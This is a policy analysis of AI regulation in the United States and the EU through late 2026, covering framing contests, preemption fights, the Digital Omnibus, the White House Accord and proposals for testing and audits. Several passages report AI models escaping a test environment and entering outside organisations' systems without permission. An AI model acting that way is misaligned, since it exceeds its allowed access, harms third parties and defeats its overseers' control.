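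This vote and the state laws contradict a strong form of the claim, that industry framing made safety rules impossible to pass. Senators had heard for years that regulation would help China, and the White House and some of the world's richest companies wanted the ban. The ban still failed, and three large states went on to regulate the most capable models.

The vote is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Cruz voted to remove the ban on state AI rules once the compromise had failed, so the 99 included people who still wanted to override the states. Many of the others cared about children, musicians or the powers of state governments, not about any of the six safety measures. Refusing to bar state rules is also much easier than writing a federal one, and Congress had enacted none of the six measures by mid-2026. The vote is compatible with a weaker claim, that the frames helped keep these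 measures out of federal law and keep state law mild.

In December 2025 Trump tried again without Congress, signing an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law, so the order relied on Justice Department lawsuits and reduced federal funding for broadband, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", an argument for uniformity much like the one Congress had written into the 1965 cigarette act.

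### The House draft of June 2026

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state AI rules in return for federal requirements on large developers. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. They would also have to hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government institute that tests AI models.

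These audits would check whether a company had followed its own plan and whether that plan reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The second check is close to setting a minimum standard. The institute would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and could revoke an auditor's licence. But auditors would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, so they would have less reason to be careful.

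In exchange, states would be unable to enforce laws aimed specifically at AI model development for three years. They could still regulate how people use AI, and people could still sue under general injury law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. The draft would also override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

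The expiry date is the main safeguard against a repeat of the cigarette laws, whose limits on the states became permanent. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, still called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group paid for advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The preemption would last three years, a long time in AI, and Congress could then extend it. However, a federal minimum would benefit residents of states that might otherwise do nothing.

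Both sponsors used the industry's frames to defend rules that much of the industry disliked. Obernolte said the draft would ensure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI", and Trahan said it would meet the dangers "without smothering American innovation". The growth and race frames were still the normal way to present an AI bill in Washington, but the draft included audits despite them.

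Opponents of the draft soon included industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, and Trump had just signed an order that made federal reviews of new models voluntary. Many observers thought the draft would not get out of committee, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026). Safety groups opposed the draft despite its audit provisions because it also restricted the states, so its defeat would not show that Congress had rejected audits.

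## When a frame is replaced: the EU from 2024 and the US from mid-2026

If the first frame to prevail limits later rules, its effects should continue after politicians adopt another. The European Union and the United States offer a test because they changed frames in opposite directions. European legislators wrote the AI Act mainly to prevent harm, but from 2024 many of them came to see slow growth as the bigger problem. In 2025 the US government tried to remove rules that hindered the industry, but in June 2026 it began restricting the industry's newest models.

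### How Europe came to write a safety law

The growth frame was part of the EU's AI Act from the beginning. The Commission's April 2021 proposal had a "twin objective" of promoting the use of AI and dealing with the risks of some uses. But the safety frame gave the law its structure, because legislators sorted uses of AI by how much harm they could do. They banned a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, imposed duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and placed few or no requirements on most others.

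In 2020 the Commission consulted the public about its plans. Its questionnaire asked people to rate the importance of six concerns about AI, such as discrimination, and six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The table gives typical ratings from 505 organisations in the EU.

| Type of organisation | Concerns about AI | Mandatory requirements |
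|---|---|---|
| Businesses and their associations | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Academic institutions | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Campaign and consumer groups | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Businesses were less worried than everyone else and wanted milder rules, but they still rated mandatory requirements as more than "important". Technology companies rated requirements much the same as other businesses did. The gap between businesses and other groups was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI industry, which suggests companies' views depended partly on how much they stood to lose.

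The questions probably raised the scores. The French aerospace company Thales complained that "the emphasis seems to be put more on concerns than on opportunities". Businesses were answering in terms the government had chosen, as American companies did in 2025 when the White House asked them about leadership in AI. A company could also call liability rules important and still want them weak. The European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, for example, warned that strict liability for AI would have "a chilling effect on innovation".

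ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still debating the bill, and the European Parliament responded by adding duties for developers of general-purpose models. In June 2023 about 150 executives signed an open letter warning that Europe would "miss the chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde". That November, France, Germany and Italy argued that these developers should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France and Germany each had a young company that hoped to compete with OpenAI. Negotiators kept binding duties, with heavier ones for the most capable models, and Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. So the growth frame had powerful supporters before the law passed, and they won concessions but didn't stop it.

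### Europe turns to competitiveness

In September 2024, a month after the AI Act came into force, Mario Draghi, who had led the European Central Bank and the Italian government, published a report on European competitiveness. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had asked for it a year earlier, while the act was still being negotiated.

Draghi's argument was a complete frame in Entman's sense. The problem he defined was that Europe's productivity had fallen behind America's, mainly because Europe had so few large technology companies. He blamed causes including fragmented markets, too little investment and too many rules, counting about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He criticised the AI Act for placing extra duties on models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, a threshold some leading models already exceeded.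 His remedy was simpler regulation and €750–800 billion of extra investment a year.

Draghi did not ask the EU to repeal the act, and most of the recommendations did not concern AI safety. But postponing a rule costs governments nothing, while the investment the report recommended would have required enormous sums. Politicians who wanted to respond quickly therefore had good reason to start with the rules.

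The first AI measure the Commission dropped was the AI liability directive, which it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of its duties had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

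European law still provides for liability, because in 2024 the EU extended its general product liability rules to software. These strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. An injured person will have to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The rules cover death, injury and damage to property but not discrimination, so the withdrawal most affected people whom a faulty system might unfairly refuse a job or a loan.

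### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to pause the main parts of the AI Act for two years, but the Commission refused. In September Draghi also called for a pause in the high-risk rules, and in November the Commission proposed one in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the national governments agreed on its terms in May 2026.

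| Rules | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | When technical standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | August 2027 | When standards were ready, and by August 2028 at the latest | August 2028 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | No delay | No delay |

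The Commission proposed postponing the rules mainly because the organisations that write European technical standards were late, and companies could not follow standards that did not exist. The late standards explain the postponement but not its length. Legislators replaced the Commission's flexible dates with the latest ones it had suggested, so the rules will not apply until December 2027 even if the standards are ready much sooner. A fixed date makes planning easier and removes the risk of an open-ended postponement. But the delay has a lasting effect, because systems that companies put on sale before the new dates can largely escape the rules.

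Legislators also used the package to ban AI tools that create sexual images of real people without their consent. Despite a general preference for light regulation, they adopted a new rule against a harm that nearly everyone recognised, as the US had done for children's data in 1998.

The liability directive and the AI Act show how much it matters whether a frame has already produced a law. The Commission could drop the directive on its own because it was still a proposal. To change the AI Act, it needed majorities in Parliament and among national governments, and it asked only for delays and simplifications. This supports the view that an early frame lasts by being written into law. The comparison is imperfect, though, because several governments had always doubted that the directive was necessary, and the new product liability rules had weakened the case for it.

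Other causes contributed to the European change. The June 2024 elections moved Parliament to the right. The Trump administration opposed European technology rules, and Vice President Vance criticised heavy regulation in a Paris speech on the day the Commission announced the directive's withdrawal. The speech can't have caused the withdrawal, since officials must have drafted the announcement earlier, but American pressure over a longer period may have had an effect.

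The duties on the most capable models survived, and an incident in July 2026 soon gave them some practical importance. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI disclosed this to both the Commission's AI Office and the public, whereas recent assessments suggest that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events. The title also includes "If We're Lucky", so the institute evidently doubts that the act would guarantee a report every time.

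### American companies ask for formal rules

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit new models for a voluntary 30-day review before release. The government soon went well beyond that, as The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) describes:

1. On 12 June the White House placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with the treasury secretary.
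2. Later that month it pressed OpenAI to limit its new model, Sol, to about 20 partners that the government had approved.
3. On 26 June it let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies. It kept Fable 5 blocked and gave no reason.

Executives who had supported Trump because he promised to leave AI alone told Politico that this was worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed. One called it "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Congress had never voted on the licensing system that Altman suggested in 2023, but companies now faced something similar, with no published criteria, fixed timetable or clear way to appeal. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, which represents leading AI companies, said there was "a real need for a formal process".

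Saif Khan, a former Biden official, said there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts" because officials had dismissed the risks. The policy window opened and officials had no workable solution ready, which is how we would expect a frame to do damage on Kingdon's account. Khan had an obvious interest in criticising Biden's successor, and the government did have an institute that tested models. But the improvised restrictions fit Khan's explanation better than the idea that officials were following a plan.

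The executives' interests had changed because, without formal rules, they now faced restrictions that may arrive without warning and last indefinitely. A company can't plan around such restrictions the way it can around a 30-day review. The executives' request therefore does not show that they had come to fear their own products.

Anthropic, by contrast, asked for stricter rules two days before the export controls. According to Quartz (2026), its proposal of 10 June would require independent safety tests of the most powerful models and let the government block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk. It would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The tests would assess the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over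 AI systems, and AI that speeds up its own development.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay accompanying the proposal, Amodei compared political institutions to a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a full day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks Trump's voluntary order should make testing mandatory, and that even stricter regulation might later be necessary.

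A testing requirement can be much weaker than it sounds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework that would require a government test before release. The testers could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore let models through by default.

### Calls to slow down

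The July incident and others like it made the safety frame much more prominent. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These employees directly challenged the race frame, since they wanted countries to cooperate on controlling the speed of development.

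In September, the legislators who had led the passage of three state AI safety laws called the incidents "a warning shot to us all" in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). They asked the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe. Even the politicians with the best record of passing binding rules appealed for voluntary action, presumably because their own laws gave nobody the power to slow development.

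Amodei called for a slowdown the same month, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea. The administration declined to help. David Sacks told Amodei to go ahead, since Anthropic was one of the companies at the frontier, and to stop pretending that it needed permission (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Constantin reports that Sacks wanted to discipline the companies through product liability and opposed a system of official approval. Sacks said of the fears about AI in a CBS News interview, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

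Sacks's answer was partly persuasive, because a company that believes its work is too dangerous can slow down without a law. But if it does so alone, its rivals may overtake it, and companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. Congress had already drafted a bill to deal with the second problem, according to Saunders, but the House had not scheduled a vote on it. The AI-related bill due for a vote that week was about who should pay for electricity infrastructure.

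House Speaker Mike Johnson went on television on the morning of 13 September to oppose a moratorium. He warned about China and said companies were responsible for making their products safe. That was the House leadership's position for the autumn, and it ruled out putting any of the six safety measures into federal law. Three months earlier, the Republican administration had stopped companies from releasing models. Republican leaders were evidently willing to restrict particular models but still thought general rules would help China.

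### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI (which later statements list under SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies accepted four layers of control, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains. On 3 December the White House published deadlines for them, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists.

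| Commitment | Deadline | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour in training and use | Plan by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Each company's standards are internal |
| An internal team to check the controls | 31 December 2026 | Size and powers of the team |
| An outside auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | When the auditor must finish |
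| An independent committee of the board to oversee the work | First review by 31 January 2027 | Companies only "aim" to meet this date |

The accord is not law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. No agency can fine a company that misses a deadline, and the auditors report to the company's board. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits by law.

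The incidents clearly influenced the companies' promises, which included making sure that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The growth frame still remained in place. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump vowed the same day not to "stifle" AI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia presented safety as the way to earn customers' trust.

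People who signed or promoted the accord disagreed about whether it was a first step. It refers vaguely to later turning the commitments into "laws or regulations". Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. Both readings have precedents. Tobacco companies offered voluntary codes to avoid legislation, while California's SB 53 turned promises AI companies had already made into legal duties. An audit that six companies are paying for anyway should be easier to require by law, though Congress may also see less need to do so.

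The task force that oversees the accord has been told to find a middle course and has 120 days to report. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it would assess the risks and opportunities of AI while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Putting an intelligence official in charge shifts AI policy towards security officials, who may take dangerous models more seriously than a commerce department would but will also tend to think in terms of rival countries.

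### Congress before and after the elections

On 7 October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, published the most demanding federal plan by a leading legislator. Under the plan, described in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), federal experts would write enforceable standards for the most capable models. Companies could not release a model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. Government and independent experts would keep testing models, and developers would have to report serious failures and disclose risks to the public.

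The plan lists principles but has no bill text. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide who said that enforcement would be worked out in later discussions and might include civil or criminal penalties. The provisions that defeated earlier bills, such as the size of fines and the number of companies covered, are therefore still undecided.

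Earlier in 2026, Cantwell had co-sponsored a bill under which the government's AI institute would develop voluntary testing standards. By October she wanted compulsory ones. Her party was still in the minority, so a change of party control can't explain her move. The incidents can explain it, because her list of dangers includes AI agents "escaping secure testing environments", which OpenAI's models had done in July.

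Senate Republicans had also shifted, though less. Ted Cruz, who had led the attempt to ban state AI laws, said he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, and the majority leader, John Thune, was working on a bill. Cruz still wanted a federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws. So did Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute, who argued that any federal law must replace state rules (Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*). A federal safety law would therefore probably still have to preempt state laws, as the House draft in June did.

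In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, mostly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The news site Transformer judged that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong legislation on AI had become much more likely.

Trump can veto the new majority's bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto threat to push the majority towards lighter rules. Londono would welcome lighter rules, but the reasoning holds regardless. A frame that has lost Congress can keep its influence through a single official, in this case Trump, whose term runs until January 2029.

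### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei set out a more detailed legislative plan on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

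Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. This can happen through costs that don't grow with a company's size. If tests and audits cost $25 million a year, that is 5 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.05 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. The larger company could welcome the rule because it hurts smaller rivals more.

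Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he argues that a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The EU uses the same threshold to identify the most capable models, and California's is ten times higher. More companies will cross it every year as computing power gets cheaper. Sacks's objection is a good one unless the bill kept the test of company size from Anthropic's June proposal, which would exclude most start-ups.

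The general charge is weaker. Giving officials the power to block training would restrict Anthropic at least as much as its smaller rivals, and a waiting period would affect the leading company first. Self-regulation, which Sacks prefers, also lets companies set their own rules. But Anthropic benefits if legislators copy methods it already uses, and its staff know more than they do about which duties would be burdensome.

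Critics of the industry share the suspicion but draw the opposite conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. On this view, the remedy for capture would be stricter rules written by someone else. Sacks's use of the word "capture" instead shifts the discussion from the danger of the models to the motives of the people asking for rules.

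### What changed American politics

Stronger models best explain the first change, because the government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 a month before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The restrictions then gave companies a reason to want formal rules. The incidents that followed best explain the employees' letter, the wording of the accord and Cantwell's move to compulsory standards.

The elections came too late to have caused any of this, although politicians may have been preparing for them. The polls described earlier showed that most Americans preferred safety rules well before June, so public opinion can't explain the timing either, though it may explain why Democrats felt safe asking for more.

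None of these causes changed the minds of the people with a veto. Trump, Sacks and Johnson were still using the race frame in September, after the worst incidents. Path dependence would predict this, but party and money explain it nearly as well. Trump had promised the industry light regulation, and several of its leaders had helped fund his campaign.

### Which safety measures returned

By December 2026, all six safety measures were under discussion in Washington again, but only as promises or proposals. The EU had turned toward competitiveness but still had more of the measures in binding law.

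| Safety measure | EU law | White House Accord (voluntary) | Cantwell's framework (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce risks, with no general duty to publish a plan | A plan for technical controls | Public disclosure of risks and safeguards |
| Incident reporting | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audits | For a few high-risk systems, from late 2027 | Yes | Yes, before release |
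| Testing before release | Yes, by the developer | Monitoring by the developer | Yes, by government and independent experts |
| Liability for harm | Yes, for defective software | No | Penalties possible |
| Official power to block a model | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw one | No | Yes, if the model has not passed its audit |

Outside audits made the most progress in the United States. No state required them in 2025, but by December 2026 Illinois had passed a law requiring them and six companies had promised to pay for them. Audits are easy to defend within the growth frame because they reassure customers and need not delay a release. Incident reporting costs even less, but the accord omits it. Cost and technical difficulty do not easily explain the omission, which may reflect the companies' wish to decide what to disclose.

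Governors had kept the power to block a model out of state law in California and New York, but the White House later used something close to it without any new law. It relied partly on export controls, which American governments had already made their main tool in the contest with China. The race frame thus gave the government access to the most intrusive of the six measures while helping to keep milder ones out of federal law. The resulting power was directed at foreign access and national security, and a government could use or drop it as it pleased. It offered little protection against accidental harm from a model at home.

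Supporters of safety rules still accept that America must win the AI race. Cantwell says the country "can lead the world in AI" by building safer systems, much as the sponsors of the House draft did in June. This argument leaves a rule vulnerable if it would slow the United States down, as Amodei's waiting period would.

Some Democrats have tried to remove that objection. Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with President Xi Jinping on guardrails for the most capable models (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). If both countries accepted the same delay, neither would fall behind the other, and Johnson's warning about China would no longer be an argument against a testing rule. Each government would need a way it trusted to check that the other's companies were complying.
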